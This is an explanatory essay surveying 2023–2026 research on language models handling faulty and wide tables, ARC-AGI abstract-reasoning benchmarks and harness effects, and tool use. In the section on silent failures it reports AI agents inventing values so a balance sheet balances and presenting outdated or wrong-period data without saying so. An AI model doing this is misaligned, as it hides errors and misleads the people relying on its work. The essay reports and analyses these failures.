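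The analyst can also use Akhtar's method of editing tables as a partial check. Changing the 2023 revenue from 1,240.5 to 1,140.5 should raise the growth rate from 12.0% to 21.8%. A model that still answers 12.0% isn't using the number in the table.

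## What happens when a table is faulty or has many columns?

A table can contain mistakes before a model ever reads it. Suppose someone copies the company's figures from a PDF into a spreadsheet, and the 2024 column slips down by one row:

| $ in millions | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Product revenue | 902.1 | |
| Service revenue | 338.4 | 1,003.4 |
| Total revenue | 1,240.5 | 385.8 |
| | | 1,389.2 |

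A program that looks up total revenue for both years finds 1,240.5 and 385.8 and reports that revenue fell by 68.9%. A careful reader would probably notice the gap at the top of the 2024 column and the extra number below the table. They could check that 1,003.4 and 385.8 add up to 1,389.2, move the column back up and get the right answer, 12.0% growth.

### Faults that a person could repair

In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026), Dutta, Nigam and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether language models make this kind of repair. They took Wikipedia tables from WikiTableQuestions and used software to add one fault to each, in a place that mattered for the answer. Some faults changed the content of cells, such as turning a 5 into an S or 1,234.56 into 1.234,56. Others shifted, merged or split rows and columns. The questions and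 right answers stayed the same.

Claude Opus 4.5 and then five people threw out altered tables that no longer made sense, or whose faults didn't change how to reach the answer. This left 506 of 3,891. Here are the results when the models received the table as text:

| Model | Code execution | Original tables | Faulty tables | Faulty tables, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 81.4% | 60.9% | 64.2% |
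| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 84.0% | 65.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 88.0% | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 87.6% | 78.9% | 84.5% |

The warning was an instruction to correct any shifted rows, shifted columns or other inconsistencies before starting. With code execution, the warning recovered about two-thirds of Claude's loss and half of GPT-5.4's. So the models could repair many of the faults but often didn't check for them unless prompted. The results table has no scores for warned models on the original tables, so it's unclear how often a warned model would alter a table that had no faults.

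Columns shifted up or down were the hardest. With text and code, Claude got 52.5% of these questions right without the warning and 57.4% with it, and GPT-5.4 got 36.1% either way. Claude did best, at 70.5%, when it had the warning and opened the table as a file. When rows were shifted sideways instead, Claude got every question right with text and code. A sideways shift often puts a name under a heading like "year", which is easy to spot, whereas a number that slips down a row still sits under a suitable heading. Only about 61 questions had vertical shifts, so the percentages for those are rough.

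The team also trained two small models on a mix of faulty and sound tables. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, improved from 30.4% to 39.1% on faulty tables and from 32.6% to 55.9% on sound ones. Much of this improvement probably came from learning to answer table questions in general.

### Finding an error and dealing with it

A slipped column still contains all the right numbers. Other faults destroy information, and then someone has to decide whether to reconstruct a value or leave it out. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, a benchmark from Google, had data experts plant five kinds of error in tables for 53 tasks. One task asks for the average taxi fare per mile. The scores below are for all tasks and come from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, with code execution:

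| Fault | Example from taxi data | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Missing value | A trip with no distance | 50.9% |
| Bad value | A fare of −1.00 | 54.7% |
| Outlier | A $10,000 fare for a short ride | 83.3% |
| Inconsistent format | "$18.50" in a column of plain numbers | 79.2% |
| Contradiction | A drop-off before the pick-up | 41.1% |

The prompt had told the model to watch for all five. Gu and colleagues noticed that code let models apply generic routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. But the benchmark accepts only one treatment for each fault. For example, if a patient's body mass index is missing and the table gives height and weight, the model has to calculate it. An analyst who dropped the row would be marked wrong, even though that choice might be reasonable.

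A wrong answer on this benchmark could mean that the model overlooked the error or that it handled the error badly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, separated the two, using RADAR tables that human reviewers had gone through by hand. They call a row critical if it contains an error that can affect the answer. Let $V$ be a set of table layouts, $R_v$ the critical rows in layout $v$, and $\hat R_v$ the rows that the model reports. The complete discovery rate is

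$$\text{CDR}=\frac{100}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbf 1\bigl[R_v\subseteq\hat R_v\bigr]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the model reports every critical row and 0 otherwise. If four taxi trips have bad fares and the model finds three, that layout scores 0. Reporting extra rows does not lower the score, so a model could get 100% by listing the whole table.

The researchers then moved the same critical rows around. The order of the rows made no difference to the right answer, but it changed how often the models found all the errors. These are the rates without code:

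| Model | Critical rows near the top | Near the bottom | Close together | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 72.3% | 56.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 46.3% |

With code, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the models answered questions about 154 tables in three versions. One was the faulty table, one had a marker around each relevant error, and one had the errors already repaired. With code execution, the models gave these shares of correct answers:

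| Model | Faulty | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Models scored 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on repaired tables than on tables with marked errors, so showing a model where an error is doesn't ensure that it handles the error correctly. Some of this gap may come from the set-up, because the markers turned numbers into text that the code had to clean up first, and models got no credit for different but defensible repairs. But Qwen Plus also mishandled errors it had found without markers. After pooling its findings from five shuffled copies of each table, it reported every critical row in 111 of 141 tables, yet it answered 39 of those 111 questions wrongly, even with detailed instructions on how to handle errors. It also raised false alarms in 10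 of the 13 tables that had no critical rows.

None of these were the strongest models of 2026. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on industrial data analyses where each step depends on a check. For example, before an engineer studies why parts vary in size, they test the measuring gauge. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, the measurements can't support the study.

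The models correctly continued 92% of the time when a check passed, but took the right route only 19% of the time when the same check failed on different data. Mistakes in the check itself don't fully explain this, because in 201 of the 272 decisions where a model had correctly reported the failing value, it still took the wrong route.

The scoring is strict because it penalises a model for running the ruled-out analysis even if the final report ignores the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports were more lenient, estimating that reports acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where a check had failed, give or take about 15 points. Telling the models that stopping was acceptable raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions after failed checks from 23% to 79%. However, the rate at which it correctly continued fell from 82% to 67%, and the other 12 models stayed below 50%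 after failed checks.

### Predicting labels from many columns

Wide tables cause a different problem, even when every value in them is correct. Suppose the lender pastes in the records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and asks the model which new applicants will repay. Unlike in question answering, the table doesn't contain the answers, so the model has to predict them by inferring a pattern from the past borrowers' records and applying it to the new applicants.

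Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, a paper from August, compared Claude Opus 4.6 on this task with eight standard statistical methods. Claude had no code or other tools. To find out whether it had memorised the public datasets they used, they hid every row with a particular label. A method that learns only from the prompt could never produce the missing label, but Claude recovered it almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. They kept 11 of 19 datasets for the main analysis and tested five possible reasons for Claude's poor results:

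| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The groups overlap | Move them apart | The other methods succeeded, while Claude improved only slightly |
| Text hides the columns | Include the answer as one of up to 60 columns | Claude usually found and copied it |
| The decimals are too long | Round to 1, 4 or 8 places | No change |
| Too many predictions at once | Ask for all, half or a quarter of them | 64.3%, 63.4% and 63.1% correct |
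| Too many columns | Vary the number by random projection | Claude got worse as columns were added |

A random projection makes a new table in which each column is a random mixture of the original ones. For example, if the random weights for a new column are 0.3 and 0.9, the scorecard applicant with an income of 42 and six years in the job gets a value of 0.3 × 42 + 0.9 × 6 = 18. Every row uses the same weights, so similar applicants usually stay similar. The researchers can choose how many new columns to make.

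As the number of columns grew, the other eight methods stayed level or improved, because more mixtures preserve more of the original information. Only Claude got worse, and from about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common label. The clearest test expanded artificial data from two columns to as many as 64. The extra columns only repeated information from the first two, so they made the problem no harder in principle, but Claude's accuracy still fell quickly.

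Garnelo and Czarnecki reject the first four reasons. A safer conclusion is that none of them is the main one, because removing a small obstacle may not help much while a bigger one remains. The mixed columns also have no meaning, so Claude couldn't use what it knows about the world, such as that missed payments tend to predict default. Nearly all the evidence comes from one model. Garnelo works at Fundamental Technologies, which builds models specifically for tables, and so has an interest in the result.

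This problem affects the analyst's growth question less than the lender's question. The growth question needs only two cells, and Claude could usually find the right column among 60, but the lender's question may depend on dozens of columns at once.

Claude's explanations of its predictions were also poor. On 14 of 20 two-column tasks, the rule it described didn't match the pattern in the data. In four of these, its predictions largely fitted the data anyway, so the rule can't fully explain how it made them. In the other ten, the predictions were wrong too, and the rule may have accurately described a bad method.

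### Wrong answers without a warning

Dutta and colleagues call confident wrong answers from faulty tables "silent failures". Ordinary files can also cause them if a model misreads the files' conventions. For *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) collected 211 sets of questions about government datasets, whose tables averaged about 210,000 rows. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, answering 39.3% of the sets completely correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 38.9%. More than half of the sets had several parts, and a model failed a set if it got any part wrong.

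About a third of Gemini's errors (32.4%) came from missing a condition the question left unstated. For example, if a town's table lists 480 men, 520 women and a total of 1,000, adding up the whole column wrongly gives 2,000 residents. Another 23.2% were mistakes in converting data, such as reading 3 April as 4 March or leaving "1,234,567" as text. The test setup had the model fix code that crashed, so most of the mistakes left after that were probably in code that ran without an error message.

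Missing or outdated information can go unreported in the same way. *AgentCheck* (2026) asked five AI agents for India's current population, and a tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three presented it as current, although the year was in the data. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) describes agents that had to review what happened after the end of a company's financial year. They had no records from that period, so they documented transactions from the year itself instead of saying that they couldn't do the review.

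An ordinary spreadsheet would also report a 68.9% fall in revenue without a warning. But most people know that a formula doesn't check whether the numbers in a table are plausible, while a fluent paragraph about falling revenue suggests that somebody has checked.

A common objection is that people miss such errors too. They surely do, but most of these studies don't measure how often. The five people in the Microsoft study judged whether altered tables were still usable, which is easier than noticing a fault that nobody has mentioned. When two of them judged the same table, they agreed 83% of the time. RADAR's main results include no human score. In DMAIC-Bench, experts agreed with 39 of 40 labels marking analyses that should not go ahead, but they didn't carry out the analyses themselves.

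Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, did have people do the work. Experts and AI agents built financial models, which are linked spreadsheets that project a company's accounts or estimate its value. Other experts then graded ten tasks:

| | Average score | Average time | Spreadsheets that needed rebuilding from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
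| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 1.0 hours | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.7 hours | 6 of 10 |

The human experts scored modestly higher than GPT-5.4 on average, and GPT-5.4 scored higher on three of the ten tasks. The experts and GPT-5.4 differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made than in their average scores. The experts' spreadsheets mostly worked, but some of their forecasts were crude, such as those that used a fixed growth rate without giving a reason. Anyone who reads the assumptions can see and dispute a choice like that.

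The agents often typed fixed numbers where formulas were needed, so the results wouldn't update when an assumption changed. In several cases they also made up values to get a balance sheet to balance. Accountants use that balance as a check, because a mismatch shows that there is an error. An invented value removes the mismatch without fixing the error.

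## Are language models weak at abstract reasoning?

Premise 3 covers abstract patterns as well as numbers. Knowing a lot of facts doesn't help with a typical problem of this kind, in which a model is shown that the list 3, 8, 5, 1, 9 becomes 5, 1, 3, 8, 9 and that 7, 2, 6, 4 becomes 6, 4, 7, 2, and has to make the same change to 1, 9, 4, 8, 5. The rule swaps the first two items with the next two, so the answer is 4, 8, 1, 9, 5.

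In 2023 language models did badly at such problems. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, tested GPT-4, several older GPT models and a number of small open models on seven sets of tasks. They converted picture puzzles into words or numbers and asked for the answer directly. These are some of the scores when the models had no options to choose from:

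| Task | GPT-4 | Text-Davinci-3 | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how a function changes a list | 51.4% | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| Continue a series of shapes described in words | 41.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Turn a list of numbers into words by a hidden rule | 30.4% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Use a pointer to pick values from a list, then apply an unknown function | 17.7% | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Work out how one coloured grid becomes another (ARC) | 11.9% | 10.5% | 0.5% |

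Some models did poorly partly because they didn't understand the request. LLaMA-7B often added more examples instead of answering, as a pure text predictor would. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, did try to answer, but it also solved only 1% of the grid puzzles. Gendron and colleagues concluded that instruction training helps a model format its answer but does little to help it find the pattern.

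Some low scores are weak evidence of poor reasoning. In one multiple-choice task, some objects turn on a light. A brown cube turns it on, a yellow sphere doesn't, and the cube and a blue cylinder together do. We can't tell whether the cylinder would turn on the light alone, because the cube was enough by itself. GPT-4 got 27.2% of these questions right, less than the 33% expected from guessing, while the much weaker GPT-2 got 37.1%. The marking counted any reply outside the three options as wrong, so the scores depended partly on how the models phrased their answers.

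### Adding in base 9

A model may also have learned a rule only in its most familiar form. Counterfactual tasks test for this by changing the form and keeping the rule. One example is adding 46 and 25 in base 9. Columns carry at nine instead of ten, so anyone who understands carrying has to change only that number in the method. In the units column, 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one nine and two, so the answer ends in 2 and 1 carries. The next column is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which makes the answer 72, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives 71.

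*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9. Lewis and Mitchell found something similar in 2024 with letter puzzles, such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" When they shuffled the alphabet, GPT models lost more accuracy than people did.

These drops are evidence that part of the skill was tied to familiar forms. They don't show that the models had no general rule, since people are also slower and less accurate in base 9. Researchers have found that some models add using internal dials that suit decimal numbers, and none of these dials gives the last digit in base 9, which helps explain the result. A model could have a good method for decimal addition and still have to fall back on written steps for other bases.

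### Is a low score proof of a missing ability?

Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, repeated Gendron's tests with the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. The model still did badly, and they agreed that it transferred poorly to new tasks. However, its score rose from 0% to 21.8% on the pointer task and from 10.8% to 26.4% on the list functions. They attribute these differences to the software that extracted answers from the model's replies.

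They then asked how much of the network had to change before it could do the tasks. An LLM begins by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and its layers work on those numbers:

$$\text{output}=f_\theta\bigl(E[x_1],\dots,E[x_n]\bigr)$$

Yun and colleagues trained the embedding table on each task and kept the layers' weights fixed. This produced near-perfect scores on the light task and the shape series, about as good as those from adapting every layer. The grid puzzles remained hard, perhaps because three-quarters of them took up more than 2,000 tokens.

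This evidence suggests that the layers could already do the necessary processing, but the input didn't reach them in a usable form. A similar experiment with pictures supports this. When the team trained a small image-processing network to feed the unchanged layers, the system scored 95.5% on the standard version of the light task, compared with 26.4% for the same model with written descriptions and no training.

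The argument is weak because the input table needed so much training. In LLaMA2-7B this table holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model. Only the rows for tokens in the puzzles matter, but a puzzle set that uses 100 different tokens would still leave some 400,000 numbers to adjust, which is plenty to store something about the task itself. Abstract reasoning also means finding a rule from a few examples, and the full training set for the shape series had 8,000.

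Yun and colleagues tested this with three variants of the shape puzzles. After training the embeddings on one variant, they needed only 80 examples of another to do about as well as training on all 8,000. They then repeated the first stage with the right answers shuffled, which left no rule to learn, and the benefit was almost as large. So most of what carried over was familiarity with the tokens, not the logic of the puzzles.

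I think Yun and colleagues are right that a low score doesn't prove that a network lacks the machinery for abstract reasoning. But someone who gives a model an unfamiliar problem can't retrain its embeddings first. If the model needs thousands of examples of each new kind of problem, it is a poor abstract reasoner for that person's purposes, even if its layers could do more with better input.

### A small grid puzzle

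The grid puzzles in Gendron's last row come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. It has since become the main test of abstract reasoning in AI. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours. The first example is

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}2&2&2\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

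Perhaps the coloured cell fills its whole row, or perhaps it spreads to the right. The second example decides between them:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&3&3\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The cell to the left of the 3 stays empty, so colours spread only to the right. The test grid has two coloured cells, in colours that neither example used:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&8&0\\0&0&0\\4&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&8&8\\0&0&0\\4&4&4\end{bmatrix}$$

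Other rules fit both examples, such as "2 fills its row and 3 spreads to the right". That rule is more complicated and gives no answer for 8 or 4. A solver therefore has to prefer simple rules and share roughly the puzzle writer's idea of "simple".

Real puzzles are harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, usually about three examples, and two attempts at each answer. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one. The rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and basic shapes.

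A person sees a grid puzzle as a picture, but a language model often receives it as one long string of text. Low scores on these puzzles may therefore partly reflect trouble reading the grid.

### From 0% to 91%

For years, language models scored poorly on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. According to Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

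ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, replaced it with harder puzzles in 2025. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format but more complex rules. These are some of the scores on it:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Best competition entry, NVARC | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% |
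| December 2026 | Best competition entry, Fields Model | 91.25% |

The competition scores come from a private set of puzzles that the developers of commercial models have never received. Entries also have to run cheaply. NVARC cost $0.20 per puzzle, while Poetiq's harness cost $31.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% for 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed it in the results of December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first.

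Most of the progress came from what Chollet and colleagues call refinement loops, in which a system tests each guess against the puzzle's examples and revises it if it fails. In the made-up puzzle, a system might first write a program that fills the whole row. Running it on the second example gives 3, 3, 3 instead of 0, 3, 3, so the system can detect the error and revise the program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which several copies of an open-weight language model write and test such programs separately. Another step compares and corrects their solutions. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

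Commercial models do something similar in their written reasoning, sometimes at great length. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, both solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000.

It's hard to say exactly how these scores compare with people's. Members of the public tested ARC-AGI-2 before its release, and each puzzle was solved by at least two of them. But between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so one that eight out of ten failed could still qualify. Although people as a group can solve 100%, the average person may score much less. This is probably why The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a score of 75% on the public puzzles as well above human level.

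### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize launched a third version, ARC-AGI-3, which replaces puzzles with simple games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. A first-time player might press a key, see a square move, notice that it stops at dark cells, and guess that the bright cell in the corner is the exit.

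The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people who were new to the game. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

In May, when the frontier models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, ARC Prize analysed 160 of their runs. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, from The Decoder, reports that ARC Prize attributed the scores to three recurring patterns of error in the models' reasoning. By July the record was still only 7.8%, set by GPT-5.6 Sol.

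OpenAI found this puzzling, because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe what they found when they looked at its attempts. The model spent a long time on each action and made little progress, much as ARC Prize had observed of GPT-5.5. But they traced much of the confusion to the harness, in two places:

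1. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them.
2. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 past grids.

A person who forgot their thinking after every key press would probably play badly too. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of losing them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

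A more elaborate harness, called Schema, raised the score much further. It requires the model to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). This score is slightly inflated because the team reran every game that scored below 80% at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. It may also not carry over to hidden games. One competitor told ARC Prize (2026) that results on the public games were a poor predictor of leaderboard results.

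Still, GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games. In July, its official score of 7.8% badly understated how well it could work out unfamiliar rules.

### Did the harness do the work?

The dispute grew in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the semi-private games, which are not public but are run through companies' systems by ARC Prize. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other harness, called a provider adapter, it also keeps its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

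| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

OpenAI's launch announcement gave only Astra's 99.9% score, while the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the harness. Both the harness and the model mattered. Changing the harness added 36 to 60 points, depending on the effort setting. Changing the model made at least as much difference in the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored up to 62.7%. The adapter was also not enough without a strong model, since GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with very similar settings.

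Effort mattered a lot in the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter. One likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at every move, and more effort helps it do that. Losing that reasoning would also explain why the worst scores were the most expensive, since a model that wastes more moves has to be called more often.

The choice of harness can change the comparison between models as well. These are the figures Faisal reports for December:

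| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by 20 points in one column and by 2.5 in the other.

Chollet is fairly relaxed about this. In a July reply to OpenAI, quoted by The Decoder, he accepted general-purpose settings as fair if they weren't made for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all customers. He saw a possible parity problem when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost. The same article's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's figure came from the public games. The Claude figure was about four times the previous record of 7.8%, so it seems to come from the semi-private games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had done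 worse.

The standard harness provides a common basis for comparing models from different companies. The adapter score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on a product, because products such as ChatGPT do keep the model's reasoning between steps.

### Rules in shorthand

ARC Prize was most interested in how Astra played. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules in its own shorthand. In a game with a rotating hub and extending parts, one of its notes began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which recorded the level, the hub's direction and the parts' lengths. Other notes matched each operation to the exact controls.

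Astra wrote down an explicit model while it played, which bears on premise 2's claim that an LLM has no such model behind its answers. A person could learn to read the shorthand, use it to predict the next grid, and check the prediction. Most written reasoning can't be checked this well, but the notes could still leave out something that influenced a move.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the result as vindication of his long-standing argument that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works. Both points seem fair. But Marcus and Lenat had proposed in 2023 to attach a separate symbolic system to a language model, and here the language model produced the symbols itself.

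The setting that raised Astra's score also hid more of what the score depended on. Between moves, the adapter carries what ARC Prize calls "opaque reasoning state", which outsiders can't read. Good play doesn't seem to require hidden state. The agents in Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 entry kept their memory in ordinary files, with confirmed rules separate from rejected guesses, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight model.

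A fully readable solver is also possible, but it scores much lower. Case and Danger built one without any neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and a person can follow every step. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

### Practice on similar puzzles

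Another objection is that models do well on ARC because they have been trained on it. Chollet and colleagues raise this objection to their own benchmark. Their test software sends grids as plain digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used to display ARC puzzles. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material.

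The hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, so training on hundreds of public puzzles, or thousands of artificial copies, prepares a model well for the kinds of rule it will meet, although knowing the colours doesn't reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. NVARC relied heavily on artificial puzzles, and o3 had trained on the public set. Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge-dependent overfitting. They can't measure how much it raises scores or tell whether developers did it deliberately.

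Very small networks show that a system can be good at ARC without being good at reasoning in general. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and adjusts itself until it finds a short description of that puzzle alone. It can't have memorised anything from other puzzles, so a general preference for simple descriptions is enough to solve at least some of the test. But neither network can do anything except solve these puzzles.

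The objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because its format was new in March 2026 and its scoring games were hidden. Developers had five months to practise on the public games before Astra's release, which may have helped. But it's less plausible that practice alone would let a model learn unseen games in fewer moves than most people need.

Premise 3 was true of abstract patterns in 2023, and it was still true for ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. By December it was false on every version of ARC, given a harness that lets the model keep its reasoning or test its guesses. Song, Han and Goodman's survey reports the view that the next-token objective helps to explain the weakness. These gains count somewhat against that view, because the systems still generate text one token at a time. However, reinforcement learning has also changed what the models learn.

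### What ARC leaves out

Success at ARC may not carry over to an analyst's work, because every ARC puzzle has a rule, the examples follow it without mistakes, and the answer is either right or wrong. Company accounts often don't meet these conditions. A model that looks for a rule behind five years of revenue may find one where none exists, or base it on a figure in the wrong row.

The puzzles and games also give better feedback than most jobs do. A puzzle solver can test a guess on the examples, and a player finds out at once whether a level is complete. Solvers get two attempts at each grid, while people at work usually act on the first answer they receive. Chollet and colleagues say that current AI can reliably automate tasks only when its training covers the subject and the results can be checked.

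ARC Prize plans a fourth version of ARC-AGI for early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Some evidence on ordinary work already exists in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

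## Can code, tools and checkers make up for the weaknesses?

A model that is bad at long division doesn't have to do any. It can write a program, a database query or a statement in formal logic, and ordinary software can then run or check it. In the earlier table, total revenue rose from $1,240.5 million in 2023 to $1,389.2 million in 2024. The analyst's growth question takes five lines of Python:

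```python
old = table["Total revenue"]["2023"]
new = table["Total revenue"]["2024"]
increase = new - old
growth = increase / old
print(f"Up ${increase:.1f} million, or {growth:.1%}")
```

| Line | What still rests on the model | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing the row and the year | Fetches 1,240.5 |
| 2 | Choosing the row and the year | Fetches 1,389.2 |
| 3 | Deciding to subtract | Gets 148.7 |
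| 4 | Deciding to divide by the earlier year | Gets 0.1199 |
| 5 | Knowing that the table is in millions | Prints 148.7 and 12.0% |

Python's arithmetic is exact for practical purposes, since its rounding errors on numbers like these appear only around the sixteenth digit. But if the model had written "Product revenue" in the first two lines, the program would still have run without an error and printed 11.2%.

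The analyst can now at least see which row the model chose. The program is also a faithful explanation of the number, because the computer got 12.0% by running these lines, whereas a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The program doesn't explain why the model chose that row, but the analyst can judge the choice without knowing why the model made it.

Ni recommends checking the model's equation before trusting a result calculated this way. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) adds that models are often unreliable at choosing a tool and combining the results of several calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors on long sums, for example, came from skipping the tool or miscopying its output. Code also didn't stop models from mishandling faulty tables.

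### With and without a calculator

Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2025), in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, measured how much the arithmetic tools contribute. They wrote questions about World Bank data, such as which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017. To answer, a model has to find the right indicator, look up the countries in the region, retrieve a value for each and take the largest. The models had 22 tools, including seven for finding data and 13 for operations such as adding, averaging and ranking. These are the results on 400 questions:

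| Model | Correct answers | Attempts with at least one failed tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 77% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 68% | 24% |
| Qwen3 4B | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 34% |

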